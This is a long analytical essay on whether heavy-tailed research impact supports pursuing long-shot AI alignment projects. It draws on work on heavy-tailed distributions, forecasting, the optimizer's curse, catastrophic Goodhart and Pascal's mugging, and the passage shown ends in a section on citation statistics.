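# Heavy-tailed research impact as an argument for long-shot alignment work

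## The argument and the terms it uses

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and keep pursuing them once the systems are more capable than the people supervising them. Some of the work is engineering, such as training methods, tests for deceptive behaviour, and monitoring. Other work is closer to basic science. Interpretability researchers study a neural network's internal parts to try to work out what it is computing, and researchers in agent foundations look for a general mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. Researchers don't agree on which of these will matter most, and each can take on only so many projects in a career, so the choice between them is important.

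A long shot is a project with a low probability of success and a very large payoff if it succeeds. An incremental project has a high probability of a modest result that extends existing work. Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, makes roughly this distinction in his own field. He describes applying sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into readable features, to a new problem as incremental. He describes deep learning theory, agent foundations and some other interpretability work as ambitious. People in this debate usually use "ambitious" to mean unlikely to succeed as well, though the two are not the same.

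The argument for long shots starts from an observation about science and ends in advice about what to work on:

1. Impact is heavy-tailed: a few projects supply a large share of all the value. Counts of citations and patents bear on this, as do experiments that measure how much of a success is luck.
2. The large results come disproportionately from long shots. The evidence here compares what risky and cautious research earn on average.
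3. A person choosing a project can tell promising long shots from hopeless ones. Studies that set forecasts, such as reviewers' scores, against later results test this.
4. Impact in alignment behaves like impact in science generally. The evidence is the record of alignment research itself, together with an analysis of what success in alignment would require.
5. Therefore long shots have the higher expected value, meaning the payoff of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Whether this follows from the premises is a matter for mathematics.

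People often argue for long-shot work from the premise about heavy tails alone, but that premise isn't enough to support the advice. If cautious, well-run projects produce great results as often as gambles do, a heavy tail is a reason to do more research, or to do it better, but not to take more risks.

The scientific evidence is also harder to apply to alignment, because citation counts are a rough measure of value in any field and will miss some alignment work entirely. Many AI safety researchers publish outside journals, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes, partly because those who expect powerful AI within a few years think they have no time for the usual process.

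### Heavy tails, and how heavy

In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are common enough to supply a large share of the total. Daniel and Todd's 2021 literature review, *How much does performance differ between people?*, uses a stricter test, based on the average amount by which values above a threshold x exceed it, E[X − x | X > x]. The tail is heavy if this average excess grows as x rises. The excess shrinks for a normal distribution and stays constant for an exponential distribution, which is the borderline case.

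Their illustration is a room that people enter one at a time. If the two tallest people so far are 2.11 and 2.12 metres, the next person to set a height record will probably do so by a small margin. The margin can be much larger for wealth. The first billionaire may well enter before anyone worth half a billion has, and may then own more than everyone else in the room combined.

Two kinds of heavy-tailed distribution come up often, the lognormal and the power law. A quantity has a lognormal distribution when its logarithm has a normal one, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply. For example, a good paper needs a good idea, a sound experiment, competent analysis and clear writing, and a failure at any one of them lowers the whole product. Under a power law, the probability of exceeding x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest value that the law covers and α sets how fast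 the tail thins. With α = 2, doubling x always cuts the probability to a quarter. Under a lognormal, each further doubling cuts the probability by a larger factor than the last, so very large values are rarer than under a power law.

Heavy-tailed distributions can be compared by their top-1% share, the fraction of the total that comes from the largest 1% of cases. This share is 10% for a power law with α = 2 and about 9% for a lognormal whose natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, so the two would be hard to tell apart in a modest sample. They differ more farther into the tail, where the top one in a million cases supply 0.1% of the total under the power law and less than 0.01% under the lognormal.

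This matters because researchers rarely know which curve they have. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman re-examined 24 data sets that earlier researchers had described as power laws. Daniel and Todd read the results as establishing a power law over every other heavy-tailed candidate in only one of them. The fitted exponent can also depend on the software. Michael Tauberg ran two standard libraries over the same record of weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list and got exponents about 0.1 apart. The implied top-1% share was 71% with one exponent and 46% with the other. Anyone who defends a long shot by pointing to results larger than any yet seen is relying on a part of the curve that nobody has measured.

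"Heavy-tailed" also covers distributions that differ widely, which is why Daniel and Todd advise against using it as a yes-or-no label. The top 1% of companies funded by the startup investor Y Combinator account for more than four-fifths of the group's market value. The top 1% of earners worldwide had 21% of income in 2005. Among scientists with long careers, the most prolific 1% write 4.0% of the papers. That distribution is heavy-tailed too, but it would hardly justify betting on a long shot, since the top 1% produce almost as large a share (3.7%) among cooks and others in jobs of medium complexity, whose output fits a normal distribution.

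### Looking back and looking ahead

Suppose a funder backs 100 projects. Once finished, 99 of them have 1 unit of impact each, and one has 99 units. The total is 198, so the top-1% share is half. These values form the ex-post distribution, which is how impact turned out across finished projects.

The funder had to choose before any of that happened, so the relevant distribution was the ex-ante one, which is how expected impact varied across the projects given what anyone could know at the time. If nobody could have singled out the winner, every project had the same expected value, 1.98 units, so the ex-ante distribution had no tail and the top-1% share was 1%. Suppose instead that a good reviewer could narrow the field to ten candidates and be sure that the winner was among them. Each of the ten would then have an expected value of 10.8 units, each of the other ninety would be worth 1, and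 the ex-ante top-1% share would be a little over 5%. The finished projects are equally skewed in both cases, so we can't tell from the skew alone how much foresight was available.

Daniel and Todd make the same point with a lottery. Winnings are extremely heavy-tailed, and the number of tickets a person buys predicts them, but expected winnings are proportional to the number of tickets. If ticket purchases are normally distributed, so are expected winnings. In general, if an outcome is the product of something measurable and some independent luck, the distribution of forecasts has the same shape as the distribution of the measurable part, however heavy-tailed the luck is. So a predictor can correlate with success even when the expected outcomes a person is choosing between are not heavy-tailed.

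They guess that ex-ante performance often is heavy-tailed in complex work, including research, because people can usually measure several of the factors that multiply together. They call this debatable and say the review left them a little less confident of it than before. Uncertainty about this doesn't justify the strong version either, because someone who gives some credence to a heavy ex-ante tail and some to a thin one should act as though the tail were somewhere in between.

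### Variance is a different property

High variance and heavy tails are different properties, though advocates of long shots often treat the terms as interchangeable. Daniel and Todd devote an appendix to the difference. Variance measures how widely values spread around their average. A coin toss for a million pounds has a very large variance but no tail, since it can never pay more than a million. A lognormal distribution can count as heavy-tailed by the test above even when its values barely differ. Either property can make an unusually good opportunity much better than a typical one, but only heavy tails make outliers dominate the total and make past experience badly understate how large the next outlier could be.

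For someone choosing research, "variance" usually describes the range of ways a single project might go, while the "heavy tail" in the argument describes how impact is spread across a whole population of projects. The project worth 99 in the example above might have been a gamble with a 1% chance of success, but it could just as well have been sound work on an important question, with everyone involved expecting it to succeed. The ex-post distribution is the same either way, so it cannot show that the winners were gambles.

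### Projects differ, and people differ

A second confusion is over whether the heavy-tailed distribution is across projects or across people. The claim that a few projects matter enormously is separate from the claim that a few people do, and the two lead to different advice.

Daniel and Todd separate ability from luck using a model that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to physics papers in 2016. The model treats a paper's citations as the product of the scientist's ability, Q, which stays constant through a career, and a luck factor, p, drawn afresh for each paper. The top-1% share is 8.7% for luck and 3.1% for ability, which is lower than for the positive half of a normal distribution. Luck therefore dominates for any single paper. Over many papers, luck averages out, and differences in ability become the main reason some scientists collect far more citations than others.

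The fit covers only scientists who published steadily for decades, and Sinatra and colleagues assumed lognormal distributions without testing alternatives. Still, it is a useful warning. Both claims can be true of the same data. The measurable predictors that Daniel and Todd found for science, such as earlier citations or scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, are all facts about people. They help an employer decide whom to hire, but the argument for long shots is about choosing projects, and they don't help the person hired choose between a safe project and a long shot.

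### Who holds the argument

Ben Pace, who works on the online forum LessWrong, made an influential version of the argument in a public debate in Berkeley about whether people worried about AI should go into policy. His opponent, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, wrote up the exchange as *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*. Pace said the wording of their disagreements was broadly accurate, but not what he would write if he had ten hours to spend on it.

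Ngo reports three claims by Pace. The first is that the impact small groups can have has become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution. The second is that people should therefore put real effort into reorienting themselves towards high-variance strategies. The third is that AI policy is a poor place to get big wins or to learn the mindset that produces them. Pace was arguing about policy, so applying his view to the choice between alignment projects is a natural extension of it. He also assumed that talented people can often identify places to win, which is a confident version of the premise about foresight. He thought the extreme outcomes were mostly good, with most projects achieving nothing and a few making a crucial difference. Readers of the write-up disputed that, pointing to small groups of committed people who had changed the world for the worse.

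Ngo disagreed with all three claims to varying degrees, in part because he thought other people would have achieved many of the famous successes anyway. Years later he changed his mind about heavy-tailed impact, saying that he had attributed certain people's successes to luck but now thought they were skilled enough to keep succeeding. He concluded that outreach should target the very best people instead of reaching large numbers and hoping that something good results. This is a claim about people, so it doesn't show that he came to favor long-shot research.

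The fullest defence of betting on improbable successes comes from philanthropy. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) described the approach of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker he co-founded that is now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough, because a few enormous successes might account for most of the good that philanthropy does. It would not require strong evidence in advance or defer to expert opinion.

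His main evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution. According to one historian, Katharine McCormick was the only funder of the crucial early research behind the contraceptive pill. He also argued that philanthropists are freer than governments and investors to back early, unproven ideas, and that venture capital already works like this.

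A few successes can't show how many comparable bets failed. Karnofsky raised the possibility of survivorship bias himself, and answered that his examples did not come from a huge pool. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) wanted an actual count and offered $1,500 to anyone who would do the study. Karnofsky wrote in his essay that he strongly believed some high-risk projects are much more promising than others, but also that hits are "rare and probably hard to predict".

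Braun wishes the median AI safety researcher were much more ambitious, and thinks jobs and funding are biased against ambition. When a reader asked whether grantmakers were too timid, he said he didn't know the current funding scene well, but knew that leading interpretability researchers could assess far more proposals than funders send them. He left open whether grantmakers could easily fix the bias. Ambitious proposals are hard to judge in any field because they tend to lack short-term milestones and often come from people without an established record. This explanation is worse for the long-shot argument than timidity would be, because if specialists with money to spend can't tell good ambitious proposals from bad ones, the premise about foresight is doubtful.

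### The case for steady work

The opposing view is that steady, checkable progress on known problems is the better bet. Its defenders can accept every figure about heavy tails given so far.

In Open Philanthropy's arithmetic, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is exactly as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, so expected value gives no reason to prefer the riskier grant. But the 10% is a guess, and the people who supply such guesses are often the ones who want to do the work. If the true chance is 2%, the riskier grant prevents 100 deaths in expectation, 400 fewer than the safe one. People can check a steady project's chance of success against similar projects, but they usually can't do this for a long shot unlike anything tried before.

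Ngo distinguishes high-impact goals from high-variance strategies. A startup with a crazy business idea should probably still run the business in ordinary ways, by joining Y Combinator, raising venture capital and following the standard advice. By the same reasoning, a person who decided to work on the risks of advanced AI when few others took them seriously has already taken the unusual risk. The high impact comes from the choice of problem, and ordinary methods may be the best way to achieve it.

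Ngo also argues that a winning idea is worth exploiting but is weak evidence of a general gift for finding more. He draws on the economist Tyler Cowen's observation that celebrated investors each saw one thing clearly and made a fortune from it for as long as it held. By this reasoning, people who were right early about AI risk should look for work that is easy given that the risk is real and given the skills they already have.

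Researchers working on a narrow, well-posed problem also get quick feedback on whether an idea is wrong, which helps them get better at having ideas. Braun describes losing some of this feedback when his team moved from toy models to real ones. A round of experiments went from less than an hour to more than three, and the measures of success, which had been fairly concrete, became less clear. He agrees that narrowly scoped research has high value and encourages it, especially for people new to research. He asks only that they know they are doing it and why.

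Ambition can also harm research directly, because a researcher who insists on a route to a complete solution will pass over odd, promising results that nobody yet knows how to scale up. A grand programme that fails takes years that could have gone to problems where progress was available. Not everyone is suited to ambitious research, either. Ngo points to people who would do well in an AI safety PhD but couldn't teach themselves to do good research from scratch, and argues that a default path is valuable for them even if it makes the community less entrepreneurial.

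The weak point of this argument is its reliance on "known problems". Checkable progress is worth little if the problems are the wrong ones, or if the results never add up to a solution in time. Ngo and Pace disagreed sharply about how likely a technical solution to alignment was. Pace thought one was improbable, but that people would probably implement it well if someone found it. Ngo thought a solution was probable, but gave only about even odds to the careful oversight that most solutions would still need. Someone who shares Pace's estimate has much less reason to be content with ordinary progress.

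## When expected value favours a long shot

A long shot that produces L units of value with probability p, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of p·L. A safe project that produces v units with probability q has an expected value of q·v. If both take the same time and money, the long shot has the higher expected value when L/v is greater than q/p, so a 1% chance beats an 80% chance only if success would be worth more than 80 times as much. This comparison doesn't depend on how skewed past results are, although that skew may help in estimating L. The numbers in this section's worked examples are illustrative.

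### What a skewed record leaves open

Suppose a field runs 100 safe projects, each with an 80% chance of producing 1 unit, and 100 long shots, each with a 1% chance of producing 50. A safe project has an expected value of 0.8 units and a long shot 0.5, so each researcher who moves from a safe project to a long shot lowers the field's expected output by 0.3 units. If one long shot succeeds, it produces 50 units and the safe projects together produce about 80, so one project in 200 accounts for 38% of the field's output. That large share doesn't show that the field should have run more long shots, because it leaves out how unlikely each one was to succeed.

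The long shots would break even if a success were worth 80 units, or if the chance of success were 1.6% instead of 1%. The record is weak evidence about which chance is right, because exactly one success in 100 attempts happens 37% of the time when the chance is 1% and 32% of the time when it is 1.6%. Even 1,000 attempts might not settle the question, since the expected numbers of successes are 10 and 16, and luck typically moves each count by three or four.

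The record can mislead in the other direction too. If 100 long shots each have a 1% chance of success, there is a 37% chance that all of them fail. A historian would then see successes only from safe work, even if a long-shot success would have been worth 500 units and each long shot had about six times the expected value of a safe project.

A famous success is therefore evidence of how valuable a long shot can be, but not of how often long shots succeed, so Wildeford was right to ask for a full count. The time each project takes also matters. If a long shot takes three years and a safe project takes one, a successful long shot in the example must be worth 240 units, rather than 80, to break even.

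### Adding up results or keeping the best one

So far this report has treated a field's value as the sum of its results. Under that assumption, a wider spread of outcomes around the same average does not raise the expected total. A hundred projects with a mean of 1 unit each have an expected total of 100 units, however much they vary.

In the first example, the long shots are worth less than the safe projects if results add up. With the same probabilities and payoffs, they would be worth more if only the best result counted, as it might if ten teams were looking for the same proof. The 100 safe projects would then be worth 1 unit in total, since one success is as good as eighty. The long shots would be worth about 32, since they have a 63% chance of at least one success.

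Lognormal distributions show how this depends on the number of attempts. If value is lognormal with a mean of 1, and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of s (its log-sd), the median of the best of n independent draws is exp(s·z − s²/2), where z is the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability 0.5^(1/n). A wider spread lowers this median through the s²/2 term, because with the mean fixed, most draws have to be worse to offset a few enormous ones. When n is above 1, a wider spread also raises the median through the s·z term, which grows with n.

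| Number of draws | Median best, log-sd 0.5 | Median best, log-sd 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 13.0 |

Judged by the median set of draws, the wider population is more than four times as good with 100 draws, but the two are level at about four draws, and with three the wider one has no advantage. The average over many sets of three is still higher for the wider population, about 2.3 compared with 1.4, because a set occasionally contains a huge value. Someone who strictly maximises expected value would choose the wider population even with three draws, but more often than not they would end up with less.

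A researcher with time for three big projects in a career should play safe if they care about their own best result, but can reasonably gamble if they care about the field's best result. In the second case, their three draws are added to everyone else's, and each matters only for how much it improves on the best so far. Suppose the best so far is worth 3 units. Another draw from the narrow population improves on it by 0.004 units on average, while another draw from the wide population improves on it by 0.3.

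All this assumes that people can recognise the best result, and that failures waste effort but do no other harm. Neither assumption would hold if developers mistakenly trusted a failed alignment method. Whether the value of alignment work depends on its best result or the sum of its results is a separate question from the mathematics.

#### Attempts that fail together

The projects' outcomes also have to be independent. Suppose all 100 long shots rely on the same assumption about how advanced AI will work, which has a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 10% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each project still has a 1% chance overall, so the expected number of successes is still one. But the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 10%, because the successes now come in clusters of about ten. If only the best result counts, the portfolio's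 value drops from about 32 units to 5.

A hundred people pursuing variations on one idea are likely to fail for the same reasons, so the chance that at least one succeeds is much lower than if their ideas were independent. Someone choosing what to work on can therefore do more good with a long shot that would fail for different reasons from everyone else's, even if its chance of success is slightly lower.

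#### Diminishing returns

A funder also has to decide how much to give each project. Returns on research usually diminish, since people tend to learn more in their first few months on a question than in their tenth year. If returns were constant, all the money should go to the project with the highest expected value.

Suppose each doubling of effort on a project adds the same value, so that a project with weight w and h hours of work is worth w·log(h). An extra hour then adds w/h. The best allocation makes this equal across projects, so each project gets hours in proportion to its weight. If a safe project has a weight of 0.8 and a long shot has 0.5, the safe project gets 62% of the hours and the long shot gets 38%, even though the long shot has the lower expected value.

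The logarithm exaggerates the case for splitting resources into small amounts, because it makes the first hour on any project infinitely valuable. Many long shots produce nothing until after several years of work, and for those a small grant may be worse than none. The result applies to fields and funders, but a single researcher who divides a week between five projects will lose much of it to switching.

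### How imperfect foresight thins the tail

People choose research projects rather than drawing them at random, so someone who could predict which projects would produce the largest results would want to choose from the most skewed population available. How much they benefit from the skew depends on how well they can predict.

Let V be a project's value, and suppose ln V has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. Let F be a forecast, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which has a correlation of r with ln V. If the two are jointly normal, then

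ln V = μ + r·s·F + s·√(1 − r²)·ε

where ε is a standard normal variable independent of F. It stands for everything the forecaster couldn't see. Once F is known, ln V has mean μ + r·s·F and variance s²(1 − r²). The mean of a lognormal variable is the exponential of its log-mean plus half its log-variance, so

E[V | F] = exp(μ + r·s·F + s²(1 − r²)/2)

Only the r·s·F term varies between projects, so expected value given the forecast is also lognormal, with a log-sd of r·s instead of s.

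If project values are lognormal, weighting each project by its value shifts the bell curve of their natural logarithms up by σ standard deviations, where σ is the standard deviation of those logarithms. The top 1% of projects start 2.33 standard deviations above the unweighted mean, so their share of the total value is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.33 − σ. When σ is 1.5, their share is 20%.

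| Correlation r | Log-sd of expected value | Top-1% share | 99th-percentile project compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (value known exactly) | 1.50 | 20% | 10.6 times |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 8% | 5.4 times |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 3% | 2.6 times |
| 0 (no foresight) | 0 | 1% | 1 times |

This quantifies the gap that Daniel and Todd describe between how results turn out and what anyone could have expected. Suppose the top 1% of finished projects in a field supply a fifth of the value. If a forecaster's predictions correlate with outcomes at r = 0.3, the expected values of the projects they choose between differ about as much as cooks differ in output. Estimating r for real reviewers requires studies of their forecasts.

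The gain from choosing among projects depends only on the product of r, the forecast correlation, and s, the log-sd. Suppose one area has ordinary projects with a log-sd of 1 and a forecast correlation of 0.5, and another has long shots with a log-sd of 2 and a correlation of 0.2. The products are 0.5 and 0.4, so a careful chooser gains slightly more from choosing among the ordinary projects, even though the long shots' outcomes vary far more.

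Even when long shots are bad bets on average, a reviewer with a little foresight may be able to pick out good ones. The 100 long shots in the earlier example have an average 1% chance of yielding 50 units. If a reviewer can identify ten with a 5.5% chance each, the other ninety have an average chance of 0.5%. The ten are worth 2.75 units each, more than three times as much as a safe project, and the ninety are worth 0.25 each. The same skill would gain much less among the safe projects, since none of them can be worth more than 1 unit. This is the strongest case for long shots, but it depends on the reviewer being able to tell a 5.5% chance from a 0.5% chance.

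The formula assumes a lognormal distribution. Under a power law, imperfect foresight might thin the tail far more or hardly at all, depending on whether luck produces the extremes, as in the lottery example.

### The optimizer's curse

The foresight formula describes someone who knows how unreliable their forecasts are and allows for it. Most people take their estimates at face value and pick the highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who do this should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. The top-ranked project is there partly because it is good and partly because somebody overestimated it.

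Their simplest case has three options, each worth exactly zero. The estimates of their values are independent and normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The gap grows with the number of options and reaches about 2.0 when there are 30.

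Real differences between the options reduce the problem, though more slowly than the original paper indicated. Smith and Winkler reported in a 2007 correction that a simulation error had made the disappointment look too small. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the estimation error, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option by 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported. The overestimate almost vanishes when the differences are three times as large.

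If all the estimates are equally reliable, the curse makes the chooser too optimistic but doesn't change the choice, because the highest estimate is still the best bet. Long shots have a more serious problem because their estimates are less reliable than those for ordinary work. A simulation in titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* isolates this effect by comparing 15 "grounded" charitable programmes with 15 "speculative" ones. The true effects of both kinds come from the same distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50 for the grounded programmes and 200 for the speculative ones.

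The programme with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Choosing the best-looking grounded programme saved nearly twice as many lives. With these settings, the best-looking speculative programme had an average estimate of about 390 lives but saved about 80. The best-looking grounded one had an average estimate of about 190 and saved about 155.

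The remedy in Smith and Winkler's paper is to pull each estimate towards a prior guess, meaning what one would have expected before doing the evaluation. The corrected figure is w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior guess, where

w = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

Here w is 0.8 for the grounded programmes and 0.2 for the speculative ones. With a prior guess of zero, a speculative programme therefore needs an estimate four times as high as a grounded one to rank equally. In titotal's simulation, the corrected ranking put a grounded programme first 90% of the time and correctly ordered the two leaders 75% of the time. w is also the squared correlation between the estimates and the true values, so the correction is another form of the foresight calculation.

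Advocates of long shots can fairly reply that the weight depends on the ratio of the two spreads, and that titotal gave both kinds of programme the same spread of true values. If the speculative programmes had a true spread of 400 instead of 100, w would be 0.8 for them as well, and the best-looking speculative programme would usually be the best choice. Uncertainty alone is no reason to discount a long shot relative to safe work, but advocates have to show that the true values of long shots vary more than the errors in people's estimates of them.

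The same correction applies to logarithms when errors multiply, which is a more realistic assumption when the estimate is a guessed probability times a guessed payoff. Suppose two projects come from the same lognormal population, and the raw estimate for the first is ten times that for the second. The better guess is that the first is worth 10^(r²) times as much, which is 2.3 times at a correlation r of 0.6 and 1.2 times at 0.3. A claim that one research direction is ten times as valuable as another should therefore usually lead to a much smaller difference in how people treat them.

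This is hard to apply to research because nobody observes the true values. The spreads of the errors and of the true values are both guesses, so the correction adds errors of its own. Projects that share an assumption also share errors, which weakens the curse, because an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't change the ranking. titotal describes a similar adjustment that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, makes by hand. GiveWell multiplies the benefit that one study found for deworming by 0.13, because nearly all the evidence for a rise in income comes from follow-ups to a single experiment.

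A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on cases where extreme performance is a sign of unreliability, so the top performer is predictably not the best. The commenter suspects that this could apply when people compare AI safety research with cash transfers, whose short-term benefits are much better understood.

### Errors with heavier tails than the truth

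When errors are normal, the correction is a fixed discount, and a higher estimate always means a better project on average. This can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa studied this in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

They write the estimate as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error, and ask how the average V among options with an estimate of at least t changes as t rises. If V and X are both normal, an extreme value of either is so rare that a very high U most likely comes from a fairly high V and a fairly high X, so the average V keeps rising with t. If the tails are heavy, a very high U most likely comes from one extreme component and one ordinary one. If X has the heavier tail, the extreme component is almost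 always the error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state this as a theorem. It requires that V has a finite mean and that X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them is almost always responsible. The tail of V must also be thinner than the tail of X by more than a linear factor. Then

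E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

so options with extremely high estimates are no better than options picked at random. A companion theorem covers errors with tails thinner than any exponential. In that case the average V grows without limit as t rises, provided that V itself has no upper bound.

Being more selective can make the outcome worse when a few ratings are badly wrong. Suppose a funder rates 10,000 proposals whose true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ratings have normal errors of the same size, but one rating in 1,000 also contains a gross mistake that adds 20 points. If the funder backs every proposal rated above 3, it backs about 180 of them, and their average true value is about 1.7. If it backs only the top ten, it backs roughly the ten proposals with gross mistakes, and their average true value is 0. Without the mistakes, the top ten would have averaged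 about 2.4.

*Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) summarises a statistical review by O'Hagan and Pericchi, who give conditions under which one should reject an outlier. Broadly, this happens when noise has fatter tails than the signal. A moderately high estimate should then raise one's opinion of a project, but an astronomical one should mostly make one doubt the estimate.

How much this matters for long shots depends on whether true quality or error has the heavier tail. A reader of Neyman's *How much do you believe your results?*, a post about noisy trials of charitable programmes, argued that the worry is usually backwards. If true quality has a fat tail and the best programme is 10 standard deviations above average, normally distributed errors hardly affect its estimate. The reader added that experimental noise should be normal, because averages of many independent observations tend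 to be. Thomas and Kwa's analysis supports the point about fat-tailed quality, since selection works very well when the true values have the heavier tail.

The second half is doubtful even for careful measurement. Bailey (2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, from medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and tests in which several laboratories measure the same thing. Disagreements of five standard errors were up to 100,000 times as common as normal errors would imply. There is even less reason to expect normal errors in estimates of a research project's value, because these usually depend on a few judgements rather than an average of many observations. One badly wrong judgement can be enough to put a project at the top of the list.

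The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the theorem. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post called it implausible, because a measure that works well on ordinary cases may be unrelated to the truth on strange ones. Thomas and Kwa agree that independence fails in practice. They expect ambitious plans to have a wider range of true values and larger errors, although a plan with a formal proof might be easy to check. Strong selection never does worse than random choice under independence, but they note that without it, selection can do worse even when the evaluator is unbiased.

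Multiplicative errors are one example of dependence, because they are larger in absolute terms for larger projects. In the lognormal case above, selection still works, but less well than it appears to. Whether selection gives a smaller gain or none at all therefore depends on the kind of error. Picking the highest estimates is still worthwhile if reviewers misjudge the size of real advantages. But if a few proposals get enormous estimates through a basic mistake, a funder would do better to check its favourites for such mistakes before funding them.

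Thomas and Kwa had in mind a proposal to have AI systems generate many alignment plans and then choose the ones people rate most highly. The number of plans could be enormous, so selection would be much harsher than in any human grant round, and rare large errors in the ratings would matter more.

### When the mean is infinite

Every calculation so far assumes that an expected value exists. Under a power law with exponent α and minimum value m, the mean is α·m/(α − 1) when α is above 1. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, even though every outcome is finite. The average of past results then never converges, because sooner or later a new result is large enough to outweigh all the others combined.

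*What's Hard About Long Tails?* illustrates this with a fire insurer that has $2.5 million in monthly revenue and faces claims of around N million dollars about once every N^1.5 months. The post puts the insurer's expected profit at minus infinity, but that would require heavier tails than these frequencies suggest. If the frequencies are for claims of at least N million dollars, α is 1.5 and claims average about $3 million a month, so the insurer still loses money on average, but a finite amount.

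A commenter on the post objected more generally that real losses have a ceiling. If every building the company insured burned down, it might owe $10 billion, and no more. Similarly, if the payoff of alignment work is a reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, it can't exceed 100 percentage points.

A ceiling on impact makes the mean finite but may not make it usable. Suppose impact follows a power law with α = 0.5, and any result above the ceiling is counted as equal to it. If the ceiling is a million times the minimum, the mean is about 2,000 times the minimum. If the ceiling is a hundred times higher, the mean is ten times higher, at about 20,000 times the minimum. Almost all of the expected value then depends on where the ceiling is, which nobody could learn from ordinary projects, however many they observed.

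### When the probability is too small to estimate

The opposite difficulty is a payoff so large that it seems to justify almost any gamble. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about it in the journal *Analysis* in 2009. In a typical version, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical benefit in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always promise more. If the promised benefit grows faster than the probability that he will deliver it shrinks, handing over the wallet eventually has the higher expected value.

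The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* describes several responses. One is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but then the answer depends on how people describe the choice. A single project with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success might fall below the threshold, while a programme of 1,000 such projects, with a chance of about 1 in 100, would be above it. Another is to treat big promises as less likely in proportion to their size, with only a 1 in 10^n chance that anyone can affect 10^n people, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

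Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that whether an action is a Pascal's mugging depends on the probability that the action makes the difference. Critics sometimes call AI safety work a Pascal's mugging, and defenders often reply that an AI catastrophe is likely, which Thornley thinks misses the point. In his example, God will toss a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is one half, but that gives you no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

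Thornley nevertheless thinks that AI safety passes this test. He says the situation is unsettled, and that anyone is at most about four acquaintances away from the heads of government and of AI companies. This is a weak argument for a high probability, since a short chain of acquaintances doesn't show how likely someone is to influence the person at the other end. It also applies more to persuasion than to technical research.

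Readers of Thornley's post made two further points. One was that defenders are often discussing what a society should do, and a government could plausibly reduce a high risk even if most individuals couldn't. The other was that acting on a tiny probability is no longer a Pascal's mugging when many such actions add up to a real change. If 10,000 people can together reduce the risk substantially, it would be absurd for all of them to do nothing because each one's share is small. This second point is convincing, but correlated attempts don't add up in the same way. If everyone's project depends on the same doubtful assumption, the group may still have only a small chance of making any difference.

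Small probabilities are also more ordinary than the mugging suggests. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of about one in a million. A technical long shot could easily have better odds than that. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a project works, a 50% chance that developers would use the result, a 20% chance that nobody else would have found it in time, and a 30% chance of a catastrophe that the result would prevent. Multiplied together, these give the project a 3 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

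This number is unreliable. If each of the four guesses is three times too high, the true figure is about 4 in a million. Experience does little to narrow the range, because even 1,000 comparable projects without a success would be compatible with a chance of 3 in 1,000. The optimizer's curse is worst when estimates are this unreliable.

The estimate also leaves out harm. A project might speed up the development of dangerous systems, or give developers confidence in a method that doesn't work. If it has a 3 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2 in 10,000 chance of contributing to one, the net benefit is 1 in 10,000, and a small error in either guess could make it negative.

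## How unevenly citations and breakthroughs are distributed

The argument's first premise is that a few projects supply a large share of all impact. This premise is the easiest to check because databases record how often researchers cite each paper. Physics Today's *Citation statistics from 110 years of Physical Review* recounts that Derek de Solla Price, building on models by George Yule and Herbert Simon, argued in 1965 that citations to individual papers follow a power law. He later proposed cumulative advantage as the cause.

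In *How Popular is Your Paper?* (1998), Redner counted the citations that 783,339 papers published in 1981 had received by June 1997. The papers averaged 8.6 citations, but 47% had none and more than 80% had ten or fewer. Only 64 had more than 1,000, and the most cited had 8,907.

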